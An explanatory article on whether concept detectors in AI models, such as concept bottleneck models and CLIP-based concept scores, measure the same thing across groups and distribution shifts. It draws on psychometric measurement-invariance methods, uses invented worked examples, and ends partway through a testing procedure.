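# Do concept detectors in AI models measure the same thing across populations and distribution shifts?

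## What is a concept detector, and when do two of its scores mean the same thing?

A concept detector is a function that takes an input, or the internal state of an AI model, and returns a number, called the concept score, for one concept. A concept here is a property that people can name and judge, such as "striped", "smiling" or "yellow crown". In some AI models, these scores are used to explain a decision to users, and in others the decision is computed from them. Like a concept score, a questionnaire score in psychology stands for something that nobody observes directly. Psychologists say that a score has measurement invariance when it means the same thing in different groups of people.

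Suppose a program identifies birds from photographs. Before naming the species, it prints a list of features that includes "yellow crown: 0.9" (the crown is the top of a bird's head). A birdwatcher who accepts this score makes at least two assumptions. The first is that the score depends on the color of the crown and not on something that often appears with yellow crowns, such as a certain kind of branch. The second is that 0.9 means the same thing for this photograph as it did for yesterday's, which was taken with a different camera in a different country. The birdwatcher can't check either assumption from the score alone, so it helps to know how the program computes it.

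### Three ways to build a detector

Most detectors work on embeddings. A neural network turns an image or a sentence into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and training arranges these lists so that inputs with similar content end up with similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows and ignores their lengths:

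cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at a right angle and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), u · v is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

The most direct way to get a concept detector is to train a network on human labels for the concept. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer of an ordinary image network to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty for differences between each unit's output and its label. Their bird photographs came from the CUB data set, which has 11,788 images of 200 species. They reduced its 312 annotated attributes to 112 yes-or-no concepts (*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy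 Comes From on CUB*, 2026). Six of these are crown colors, according to the concept list in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). Because the annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows were labeled "black wings", every crow got that label.

That vote changes what the detector measures. Some photographs are now labeled with a feature that nobody can see in them, because a leaf or the bird's posture hides that part of the body. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) had to exclude such photographs because people needed to be able to judge the pictures for themselves. Training on these labels raises the "yellow crown" score even for a bird seen from below, if its species usually has a yellow crown. Whether this is a mistake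 depends on whether "yellow crown" should describe the crown in this picture or the usual crown of the species.

A second method looks for the concept inside an existing network. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect a small set of pictures of, say, striped things (30 images from a search engine can be enough) and a set of random pictures. They run both sets through the network and record the activations, the numbers that one layer produces. Then they fit a linear classifier, which places a flat boundary between the activations of the two sets. The concept activation vector for "striped" is the arrow perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side. Kim and colleagues sort new pictures by a concept score, which is the cosine similarity between this vector and a picture's activations.

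They mainly used the arrow to measure how much the network's "zebra" output changes when the activations move a little way along it. This indicates whether the label depends on stripes, not whether a given picture has any. They also warned that the procedure returns an arrow for any two sets of pictures, including two random sets. They therefore repeated the fit many times, typically 500, against fresh random pictures, and dropped any concept whose results were not consistent across the runs.

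Zero-shot concept scores need no example pictures. They come from models that embed images and text in the same space. The best known is CLIP, from the AI company OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million internet images and their accompanying text. Training on a batch of N image-text pairs raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false pairings. To score an image for a concept after training, one embeds the concept's name with CLIP's text encoder and takes the cosine similarity between that embedding and the image's.

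This is easy to do, but it leaves several choices open. The first is the wording. Radford and colleagues note that "crane" names both a bird and a machine, and that CLIP's text encoder can't tell which is meant from the word alone. "Yellow crown" has the same problem, since it fits a king's headgear at least as well as a bird. Their default remedy is to put the name into a sentence, "A photo of a {label}.", and to add the category where that helps. Another choice is the scale. To pick one label out of several, Radford and colleagues multiply the similarities by a constant and pass them through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. A label's probability then depends on which other labels are on the list. Concept detectors often keep the raw similarity instead. *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses CLIP similarities to grade image captions, found no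 negative values in four collections of images and text and, as quoted in *Faster Diffusion* (2023), generally saw values from roughly zero to roughly 0.4. It also warned that a different CLIP model could have a different spread. A raw score of 0.3 may therefore be high, and there is no agreed value at which the concept counts as absent.

The methods can also be combined. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues train one linear layer that maps another vision model's embeddings into CLIP's space, so that a phrase can replace Kim and colleagues' example pictures even for a model that was not trained on text. Detectors from all three methods can share the name "yellow crown" but disagree about the same bird. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), separates concept semantics (which concepts a model uses and what they mean)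 from concept grounding (how the model detects them in data).

### From concept scores to a label

A concept bottleneck model puts the detectors in the path of the decision. It first computes the concept scores and then predicts the label from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues write this as f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into concept scores and f, the head, turns the scores into a label. For birds their head is a single linear layer:

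label scores = W × concept scores + b

W is a table with one row per species and one column per concept, and b holds one constant per species. With 200 species and 112 concepts, W has 22,400 weights. The model predicts the species with the highest label score. Because each label score is a sum with one term per concept, a person can see how much "yellow crown" contributed to it. A person can also correct a wrong concept score and have the head recompute the label, which is called a concept intervention.

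In a made-up example with two concepts and two species, a photograph of a bird scores 0.9 for "yellow crown" and 0.2 for "striped wing". Species A has weights 2.0 and 0.5 and the constant −1, so its label score is 1.8 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.9. Species B has weights −1.0 and 1.5 and the constant 0, so its label score is −0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6. The model predicts A. In a second photograph of the same bird, taken in poor light, the "yellow crown" score drops to 0.3 although the crown is just as yellow. A's label score falls to −0.3, B's rises to 0, and the model predicts B. The head used the same weights both times, because it has one weight for each species and concept and applies it to every photograph, regardless of where the photograph came from.

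Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes for setting the weights. In independent training, the head learns from the true concept labels and receives the detectors' scores only after training. In sequential training, the detectors are trained first and the head learns from their scores, so it can adapt to their errors. In joint training, both parts learn together, and a setting λ determines how much the concept labels count relative to the final label. The scores can then move away from the concept if that improves prediction of the final label. This allows leakage, which is information about the label that reaches the head without being part of what the concepts' names mean.

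Later designs drop the concept labels. The label-free version that *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes trains a concept layer to match CLIP's similarities, standardizes the scores, and fits a sparse linear head, in which most weights are zero. Standardizing normally means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the reference images. This helps with CLIP's odd range, but it makes the score's meaning depend on which reference images were used. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues also do without a fitted head. They compute concept scores for both the image and the name of each species, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and add up the products. The name's concept scores replace a row of W.

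### More of the concept, or more score for the same amount

In measurement theory, a construct is the quantity that a measurement is meant to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes constructs as unobservable abstractions, such as socioeconomic status, that a measurement model links to observable data. Some concepts, such as a yellow crown, can be checked by anyone with a clear view, while others, such as "toxic" or "trustworthy", are constructs in the full sense. A group is any set of cases with something in common, such as people of one gender, photographs from one camera, or comments from one website. A domain is a kind of data with its own source and look, such as photographs as opposed to sketches. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data the model is later used on.

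In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri and colleagues describe such a shift between ImageNet, a standard collection of training photographs, and ObjectNet, whose photographs come from inside people's homes. Scores for "indoors" are higher in ObjectNet, which is easy to explain because more of its pictures were taken indoors. But if we didn't know where the photographs came from, we couldn't rule out that the detector was responding to clutter, or to the cameras people use at home.

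A group can score higher because it has more of the concept, or because the detector gives it a higher score at the same level of the concept. Only the second is a failure of measurement. *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Methods for Factorial Invariance with Latent Distribution Heterogeneity* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with school tests. If mathematics majors beat psychology majors on a mathematics test, they probably know more mathematics. If men beat women on a verbal analogy that mentions Joe Montana, an American football player, the gap may only reflect who has heard of him. The usual terms, given in *Score‐based tests for parameter instability in ordinal factor models* (Classe, Debelak and Kern, 2025), are "impact" for a true difference between groups on the construct being measured, and "differential item functioning" for a difference in how people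 at the same level of the construct respond to an item.

Average scores cannot separate the two. The simplest measurement model, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out for personality tests, is

score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The intercept is the expected score when the construct is at zero, and the loading is how much the score rises when the construct rises by one unit. As an invented example, suppose we compare forest photographs with garden photographs, using a "yellow crown" detector that has a loading of 0.8 in both.

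| What is going on | True average (forest, garden) | Intercept (forest, garden) | Average score (forest, garden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden birds have yellower crowns | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.66 |
| The detector scores garden photographs higher | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.10, 0.26 | 0.50, 0.66 |
| Garden birds have yellower crowns, but the detector scores garden photographs lower | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.10, −0.06 | 0.50, 0.50 |

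The first two rows have identical averages, but for opposite reasons. The last row is arguably worse, because its equal averages look reassuring and hide both the true difference and the detector's error.

Measurement invariance rules out the detector's part in such differences. It holds if, among cases with the same true level of the construct, the scores have the same distribution in every group. Sühr and colleagues take the formal version from the psychometrician William Meredith:

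F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is the score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the true level of the construct, g is the group, and F is the distribution of the scores given the variables to the right of the bar. The condition holds if the group adds no information about the score once the true level is known. The groups can still differ in ξ by any amount. A detector violates the condition even if, at the same true level, its scores have the same average in every group but are noisier in one. Psychologists therefore break the condition down into four increasingly demanding levels. The groups don't have to be groups of people. In Gideon Mellenbergh's general definition, which *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* reproduces, g can be any variable, so it could be the camera, the hospital or the degree of blur.

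Invariance is necessary for comparing scores between groups, but it is not enough to make a detector good. A function that returns 0.5 for every picture satisfies the equation. High overall accuracy does not establish invariance. Wang and Song (2026), writing about language models that classify text, argue in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* that a valid instrument has to apply the same construct to every group it measures, and that overall agreement with human labels does not show that it does. If a detector makes 40 errors on 1,000 photographs, its accuracy is 96 percent. But if 50 of the photographs are from gardens and all 40 errors fall on those, its accuracy on garden photographs is 20 percent.

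The equation matters in practice to anyone who oversees a model's decisions through its concepts. Koh and colleagues also built a concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays, which estimates the severity of arthritis from ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. Suppose a second hospital's machine produces sharper edges, so the detector scores bone spurs one grade too high there. The same score then means smaller spurs at the second hospital, and a radiologist who reviews every patient with a score of 2 or more will review some whose spurs would have scored only 1 at the first. She can't tell from the scores whether the detector is miscalibrated at the second hospital or the patients there are sicker. She therefore loses an advantage that Knab and colleagues attribute to these models, which is that a person can tell whether an error began in detecting a concept or in reasoning from it.

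She could find out by grading a sample of X-rays from both hospitals herself and comparing her grades with the scores. Psychologists rarely have that option, because nobody can directly observe a respondent's true level of extraversion. Instead, they ask several questions about the same trait, and their tests of invariance use the pattern of answers across those questions.

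## How do psychologists test whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in every group?

Psychologists fit a statistical model to every group's answers at once. They first let the model's parameters differ between groups, then force them to be equal and check how much worse the model fits the answers. If the fit is only slightly worse, they conclude that the questionnaire works the same way in every group. They disagree about how much worse is too much and what to conclude when a questionnaire fails the test.

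Suppose 400 students and 400 retirees rate four statements about extraversion from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): "I talk to strangers", "I enjoy evenings with friends", "I like attention" and "I often go to parties". The retirees' totals are lower on average. They may be less extraverted, or they may be just as extraverted but get fewer invitations.

### From the definition to a testable model

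Psychologists test whether Meredith's equation, already given for concept scores, holds for the questionnaire. Here X stands for the answers, ξ for extraversion and g for being a student or a retiree. In *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, Meredith (1993) points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not once each sex is also divided by age, so a pass applies only to the groups compared.

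Since nobody can observe ξ, psychologists add an assumption about how the answers arise. The one-factor model applies the earlier formula for a score to each question i:

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢ ξ + eᵢ

Each question has its own intercept τᵢ and loading λᵢ, and its error eᵢ is unrelated to ξ and to the errors on the other questions. Three facts about each group follow:

- average of xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢ × (average of ξ)
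- covariance of xᵢ and xⱼ = λᵢ × λⱼ × (variance of ξ)
- variance of xᵢ = λᵢ² × (variance of ξ) + (variance of eᵢ)

Covariance measures how strongly two answers rise and fall together. A psychologist can compute the left side of each equation from the questionnaires, then look for intercepts, loadings and error variances that reproduce those values. Extraversion has no natural unit, so psychologists usually set the students' average extraversion to 0 and its variance to 1. In this example, the students' intercepts are 3.0 for strangers, 3.5 for friends, 2.8 for attention and 3.0 for parties, and their loadings, in the same order, are 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9.

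The covariance between the strangers and parties questions is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If retirees differed less from one another in extraversion, with a variance of 0.5, all six covariances would halve. If instead the party question's loading were 0.3 among retirees, only the three covariances that involve parties would fall, each to a third of its value. Because these patterns differ, several questions about one trait can partly substitute for observing it directly, which a single question could not do.

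### Four levels of invariance

Configural invariance requires the same questions to reflect the same construct in both groups, though all the numbers may differ. It fails if party-going among retirees depends on health and is unrelated to their other three answers. The total score would then mix extraversion with health, but only among retirees. Configural invariance is not enough to justify comparing scores, but the other levels are meaningless without it.

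Metric invariance (or weak invariance) also requires equal loadings in both groups. One more unit of extraversion then raises the answer to any given question by the same amount in both groups, so a psychologist can compare how widely students and retirees vary in extraversion. Many psychologists would also compare how strongly extraversion is related to, say, sleep in each group, but that takes a further check because one of the questions may be related to sleep apart from extraversion. Metric invariance fails if the party question has a loading of 0.9 for students and 0.3 for retirees. Shy and outgoing retirees would then give nearly the same answer to it.

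Scalar invariance (or strong invariance) adds equal intercepts. Students and retirees who are equally extraverted then give the same answers on average, so a difference between the groups' averages must come from extraversion. Researchers need this level of invariance to compare group averages, which is usually their goal. Meredith stresses that testing for it requires modeling the averages as well as the covariances, because covariances contain no information about intercepts.

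Suppose it fails because the intercept of the party question is 2.4 for retirees instead of 3.0, and the two groups are equally extraverted. Students will average 12.3 in total and retirees 11.7. The four loadings add up to 3.0, so anyone who assumes the totals are comparable will conclude from the 0.6-point difference that retirees are 0.2 standard deviations less extraverted.

Strict invariance also requires equal error variances across groups. For example, an agency might hire as hosts all applicants who total more than 15. An applicant half a unit above the students' average has an expected total of 13.8, so they would get the job only by luck. If the errors follow a bell curve and everything else is equal, the chance of this is about 20 percent in a group where each answer has an error variance of 0.5, and about 27 percent in a group where it is 1.0. Meredith considers such a difference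 unfair, because people with the same qualifications would have different chances depending on their group. Among applicants whose expected total is above 15, those in the group with the larger error variance are at a disadvantage.

Many researchers never test strict invariance because it is hard to achieve and comparing averages does not require it, according to *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024). But Wu, Li and Zumbo call it a necessary condition for comparing constructs. Whether it is needed seems to depend on how the scores are used, since noise that averages out over 400 retirees can still distort one applicant's score. Even strict invariance doesn't guarantee that a student and a retiree with the same total have the same expected extraversion, which is a separate condition called person comparison invariance.

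There is also a small gap between strict invariance and Meredith's definition, which covers the whole distribution of answers. The model's error term combines random error with whatever is specific to one question, and their sum could be the same in both groups even if the parts differ. Meredith thinks this is extremely unlikely and says that strict invariance "almost certainly" brings equal averages and variances at each true level, but he doesn't prove it.

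### Fitting the models and comparing them

Psychologists usually test this with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. "Confirmatory" means that they decide beforehand which questions belong to which construct. A program then finds the parameters that bring the model's averages, variances and covariances as close as possible to the observed ones, and summarizes the remaining mismatch in a number called chi-square (χ²). Psychologists first fit the configural model, then require equal loadings across groups, then equal intercepts and, if wanted, equal error variances. Each model is a restricted version of the previous one (the models are "nested"), so the mismatch can only stay the same or grow.

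The example has 28 observed numbers, 14 in each group: four averages, four variances and six covariances. The configural model has 24 free parameters, which leaves 4 degrees of freedom. Equal loadings remove four parameters, but the psychologist can now estimate the retirees' variance in extraversion instead of fixing it, so the metric model has 7 degrees of freedom. The scalar model has 10 for the same reason, since equal intercepts make the retirees' average extraversion estimable. Invented but plausible results might look like this:

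| Model | χ² | Degrees of freedom | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 8 | 4 | 0.996 |
| Metric | 12 | 7 | 0.995 |
| Scalar | 100 | 10 | 0.910 |
| Scalar, but with a separate party intercept for retirees | 15 | 9 | 0.994 |

χ² rises by 4 from the configural to the metric model, which has 3 more degrees of freedom. If the loadings were equal, a rise at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. χ² rises by 88 from the metric to the scalar model, which would practically never happen by chance.

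The trouble with this test is that χ² grows with the number of respondents. With ten times as many people and the same slight mismatch, the part of χ² that isn't due to chance would be about ten times as large, so a big survey will reject invariance over trivial differences. The comparative fit index, or CFI, is less affected. It compares a model with a baseline model in which the answers are unrelated to one another:

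CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ² of baseline − df of baseline)

Here df means degrees of freedom. The baseline model in the example has a χ² of 1,012 with 12 degrees of freedom. The scalar model's CFI is 1 − 90/1,000 = 0.910. Adding respondents increases the top and bottom of the fraction together.

In 2002, Cheung and Rensvold simulated two groups, compared 20 fit indices and recommended judging invariance by the changes in CFI and two less common indices. They found that these changes did not depend on sample size or model complexity. Under the resulting rule, researchers reject invariance if CFI falls by more than 0.01 from one level to the next. The example passes the metric step, where CFI falls by 0.001, but fails the scalar step, where it falls by 0.085. Researchers often also apply a limit of 0.01 to increases in another index, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA).

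A threshold derived from simulations applies only to conditions like those simulated. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated data that violated invariance and found that a CFI change of 0.002 seemed to work well as a cutoff. For metric tests with many groups, *A Causal Framework* cites a proposal to allow CFI to fall by 0.02. These limits differ by a factor of ten, although they are meant for different situations. Khademi, Wells and Oliveri (2021), in *Examining Appropriacy of CFI/TLI Cutoff Value in Multiple-group CFA Test of Measurement*, doubt that a cutoff of 0.01 suits questions with two possible answers, or every estimation method, sample size and degree of complexity.

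They also criticize earlier work on cut-offs for often ignoring the consequences, which seems the more serious problem. A reader can't work out from a fall of 0.085 in the CFI that the retirees' average is off by 0.2 standard deviations. That number comes from the intercepts and loadings, and a researcher who reports only "scalar invariance rejected" leaves it out. The procedure also only compares one model's fit with another's, so if the configural model describes the answers badly, a small further loss of fit is no evidence that the questionnaire works.

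### Why some questions have to serve as anchors

When a level fails, the psychologist can look for the questions responsible. A modification index estimates how much χ² would fall if one of the forced equalities were dropped. In the example, it would be largest for the party intercept. The last row of the table gives the result of letting that intercept differ while keeping the other equalities, which is called partial invariance. The retirees' average extraversion is now estimated from the other three questions, and the false difference of 0.2 disappears. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, examined mood ratings from Minnesota and China this way and concluded that a few non-invariant questions need not prevent a comparison.

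The psychologist can't let every intercept differ, however. The answers would then fit more than one account of the groups equally well:

| Question | Average answer (students, retirees) | Retirees' intercept if they are as extraverted as students | Retirees' intercept if they are 0.67 units less extraverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.53 |
| Friends | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.90 |
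| Attention | 2.8, 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.27 |
| Parties | 3.0, 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.00 |

Each of the last two columns reproduces the retirees' averages exactly. For the strangers question, 3.53 − 0.8 × 0.67 is again 3.0. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, state the general rule that adding any amount c to a group's average on the construct and subtracting loading × c from each of its intercepts leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. Collecting more responses therefore would not help distinguish between the two columns.

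An anchor is a question whose parameters the psychologist assumes are equal across groups, in order to put the groups on a common scale. With the strangers question as the anchor, the retirees are as extraverted as the students and the party question is biased. Using the party question instead makes the retirees look much less extraverted and the three unbiased questions look biased in the retirees' favor. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions in which a wrong anchor also makes three invariant questions appear biased and hides the anchor's own bias.

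Most people would prefer the account in which only one question has changed. Several methods turn this preference into a rule. One such rule is to choose the scale on which the changes in the intercepts add up to the smallest total. That total is 0.6 if the groups are equally extraverted and 1.4 if the retirees are less so. The rule gives the wrong answer if three of the four questions have changed. Alignment, which Cheung (2025) lists with modification indices among current methods in *Measurement Invariance*, similarly looks for a scale that leaves a simple pattern of differences. Other procedures start with provisional anchors, remove the suspicious ones and repeat until the set stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that this does not prove that the remaining anchors are invariant.

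Some distortions can't be detected whichever anchor is chosen. If retirees are more reluctant to agree with any statement, and this lowers their answer to each statement in proportion to its loading, the data will look the same as if retirees were less extraverted.

Psychologists also haven't agreed on how many anchors make a comparison safe. Meredith had a deeper worry, based on his own data from 86 women and 71 men in their early fifties who had taken twelve cognitive tests. A model in which all sex differences came from three shared abilities fitted badly (p = 0.002). The fit became fully satisfactory only when he allowed some tests to have their own sex differences, in both averages and error variances. He then proved that this model, although it described women and men well as two groups, could not hold for the combined population. A model with a few exceptions may therefore fit every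 group without describing any single way in which the tests work.

### Testing one question at a time

Educational testers approached the same problem one question at a time. They can check a question for differential item functioning without fitting a factor model by matching people from different groups on their total score on the other questions, then comparing their answers to that question.

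Suppose the party question allows only yes or no. The tester sorts people into low, middle and high levels by their total on the other three questions, then takes 60 students and 60 retirees from each level. The table shows how many say yes, with two possible results for the retirees.

| Total on the other questions | Students | Retirees, uniform case | Retirees, non-uniform case |
|---|---|---|---|
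| Low | 20 | 12 | 30 |
| Middle | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| High | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the levels into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ (A × D / N) / Σ (B × C / N)

At each level, A and B are the numbers of students who say yes and no, C and D are the corresponding numbers for retirees, and N is the total number of people. Σ means adding up over the levels. An odds ratio of 1 means that matched students and retirees have the same odds of saying yes. In the uniform case, the ratio is (8 + 10 + 10) / (4 + 5 + 5) = 2, so students have twice the odds of matched retirees. This case is called "uniform" because the ratio is the same at every level, also 2.

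In the non-uniform case, the size of the gap depends on the level. In this example, quiet retirees go to more parties than quiet students, and outgoing retirees go to fewer than outgoing students. The odds ratio is 0.5 at the low level, 1 in the middle and 2 at the high level, and the formula gives (5 + 7.5 + 10) / (10 + 7.5 + 5) = 1. The Mantel-Haenszel method would detect no difference between the groups, even though half the retirees say yes to the question regardless of how they answer the others. A case can be non-uniform without the curves crossing, but the average is so misleading here because they cross.

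Logistic regression can pick up both cases. In the form that Martinková, Netík and Hladká (2024), in *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive ShinyItemAnalysis Modules*, give, it models the logarithm of the odds of a yes as

ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃GS

S is the matching score, and G is 0 for students and 1 for retirees. The coefficient b₂ measures uniform differential functioning, and b₃ measures the non-uniform kind. If S is −1, 0 and 1 for the three levels, b₁ is 0.69 in both cases. The uniform case has b₂ = −0.69 and b₃ = 0, and the non-uniform case has b₂ = 0 and b₃ = −0.69. In the factor model, b₂ corresponds to a difference in intercepts and b₃ to a difference in loadings.

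The matching score serves the same purpose as the anchor and has the same weakness. If retirees also answer the friends question differently, matching on a total that includes it pairs the wrong people. Even if all the questions are sound, two people with the same total may differ in extraversion, because totals contain error. Wallin and Huang note that the total captures all the information the answers contain about the construct under the Rasch model, in which all questions discriminate equally well, but not under more flexible models. Under those models, if one group has more of the construct than the other, matching on totals can make an unbiased question look biased.

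A flagged question also isn't necessarily unfair. Martinková and colleagues explain that it may have been flagged because it unintentionally measures a second trait, and someone has to read the question to decide whether that trait belongs in the test.

### How strict should the requirement be?

Researchers often skip the tests. *A Causal Framework* reports a review of 918 comparisons of group averages in the journals *PLOS ONE* and *Psychological Science*. The articles mentioned measurement invariance for 40 of these comparisons, about 4 percent, and the reviewers could not reproduce any of the tests. Some researchers skip the tests because they think the requirement is mistaken.

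The political scientist Christian Welzel compares values across countries, where questionnaires regularly fail invariance tests. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), he objects that scholars using these tests judge measures by "internal coherence", or how the questions relate to each other, and throw out measures with strong "external linkages", which correlate with other things as theory predicts. *Non-invariance* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) adds that much non-invariance is a mathematical effect of answer scales with fixed ends, not a result of cultural differences in how people understand the questions. The rejoinder *Against the Mainstream* supports this with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration.

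In a very extraverted group, a typical member's answer to the strangers question might be 4.6. Someone one unit more extraverted would answer 5.4, but the scale stops at 5, so the gap between their answers shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4. The apparent loading shrinks too, even though both people understood the question. Welzel and colleagues are right that a failed test does not prove misunderstanding, but the failure can still matter, because the scores understate how much these two people differ.

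Bart Meuleman and co-authors reply that ignoring non-invariance distorts conclusions, because differences in measurement can be mistaken for differences between groups. Correlating the scores with external variables can't rule this out, since doing so already presupposes that the scores are comparable. Suppose researchers give the extraversion questionnaire in twenty towns, and the richer towns have more parties. Average totals will rise with wealth even if people are equally extraverted everywhere. A researcher who expected extraverts to prosper would take the correlation as proof that the questionnaire works. This seems a good objection to relying on any single correlation, although if a measure correctly predicted many unrelated things, its success would be harder to explain as a difference in measurement.

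More recent work divides along similar lines. The talk *The mismeasure of culture* traces the invariance requirement to concerns about fairness in selecting individuals, and argues that it is rarely appropriate for cultural constructs, which need only show external validity at the group level. Meredith's paper, which defines fairness in admissions and employment, fits this history. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on related work, agrees that invariance should not be a prerequisite but questions whether correlations between countries' scores and outside indices can replace it.

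The psychometricians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke even deny that invariance is necessary for a meaningful comparison. They point out that a failure of scalar invariance only means that the difference between groups varies from question to question. Researchers can average over questions, just as medical researchers report the average effect of a drug although it varies from patient to patient. If the designers of the questionnaire considered party-going part of extraversion, then going to fewer parties is part of the retirees' lower extraversion, and excluding the question changes what the questionnaire measures. They also object to partial invariance with three or more groups, because Poland and Germany may be compared on different questions from Poland and Austria. They would rather keep all the questions, use a model with equal parameters across groups even though they know it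 is wrong, and count the variation between questions as extra uncertainty in the result.

Whether the average over a questionnaire's questions can be wrong depends largely on whether something outside the questionnaire determines what is being measured. If the questions themselves define extraversion, it is hard to say in what sense their average could be wrong. But if there is an independent check, such as a doctor's examination for a questionnaire about mobility, a question that misleads about one group is wrong for that group, and averaging it with the other questions keeps part of the error.

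Bratt's *Benefits of a pragmatic approach* cites David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner, also on the critical side, for a practical difficulty with factor scores, which are a factor model's estimates of the construct. The scale of these scores changes from one data set to another, which makes them awkward for tracking countries over time, whereas a plain average of the answers stays on the scale from 1 to 5.

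### Asking why invariance fails

The critics and defenders mostly argue about whether a failed test should stop a comparison. *A Causal Framework* treats a failed test as a finding to explain. It represents the questionnaire as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Extraversion has an arrow to every answer, and invariance holds if a group characteristic can affect the answers only through extraversion. A failure means that there is some other path. That path could run through age, income, health or free evenings, and a test that compares only students with retirees does not reveal which.

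A simulation in the same paper shows how the usual test can mislead. The construct affected the answers more strongly in older people, with each loading set to 0.6 + 0.3 × age (in standardized units). The two regions, "western" and "eastern", differed only in average age, by half a standard deviation. Multi-group factor analysis by region rejected metric invariance, as the RMSEA rose by 0.028. A researcher would probably have looked for a cultural explanation, even though only age caused the difference. A more flexible method, moderated nonlinear factor analysis, lets the loadings and intercepts depend on several characteristics at once. It estimated an effect of about 0.3 for age and none for region.

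Real answers gave the opposite result. The data came from 2,911 western and 2,941 eastern respondents to five questions about impartial beneficence, the view that no individual matters more than another. The analysis left out younger western respondents to create an age gap for the demonstration. Age did not affect the loadings or intercepts, but region did, mainly the intercepts. At the same level of the construct, western respondents agreed more with three questions and less with a fourth.

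This approach is limited to causes that someone thought of and recorded. Computer-based tests make recording them easier because they log what people do before they answer. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (Hwangbo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs from an international survey of adult skills to identify and reduce sources of group differences that are unrelated to the skill being tested. For the extraversion questionnaire, a psychologist could ask people how many invitations they get. If invitations explain the problem with the party question, students and retirees who are equally extraverted and get equally many invitations should give the same average answer to it.

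## How can these tests be run on concept scores?

For a concept detector, these tests treat images or texts as the respondents and the detector's scores as their answers. If people have labeled some of the inputs for the concept, an ordinary regression is enough, and about a hundred labels can reveal a large failure. Without labels, researchers can fit the multi-group factor model to scores from several prompts for the same concept. This version is weaker because, when the detector scores one group too high, it can look as if that group has more of the concept.

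| Questionnaire | Concept scores |
|---|---|
| Respondent | An image or a text |
| Question | A detector, or one wording of a prompt |
| Answer | The concept score |
| Construct, such as extraversion | The true presence of the concept |
| Groups, such as students and retirees | Inputs from two cameras, hospitals, websites or populations |

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) compares test questions to a model's input features, and notes that a test score is usually a sum of the answers, sometimes weighted. A concept bottleneck model fits this almost literally, since its linear head adds up weighted concept scores. But then each question is a different concept, and the construct being measured is something like the bird's species. To test whether "yellow crown" means the same thing in two groups, we need several measurements of the yellow crown itself, or a reliable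 label for it.

Sühr and colleagues point out that research on fairness treats the model as the instrument and people as its subjects, while evaluations of language models treat the model as the subject. They gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, a personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. The statement about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness among people but 0.25 in GPT-4, so the trait accounted for 36 percent of the variance in people's answers and about 6 percent in GPT-4's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites further failures of human questionnaires on language models, including scores that differ by 5 to 20 percent between translations of the same question. These results show that the calculations work on a machine's output, but they aren't evidence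 against concept detectors, because the language models were answering the questions, not measuring anything.

### With human labels

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a concept and two groups of inputs, and have people label each input for the concept without seeing its score. Each group needs inputs with the concept and inputs without it.
2. Compute the concept score of every input.
3. Fit the regression below.
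4. Compare the spread of the errors in the two groups.

score = b₀ + b₁C + b₂G + b₃CG + error

C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and G is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. Group A's intercept is b₀ and its loading is b₁. As in the regression for differential item functioning, b₂ is the difference in intercepts and b₃ is the difference in loadings. Step 4 covers the error variances.

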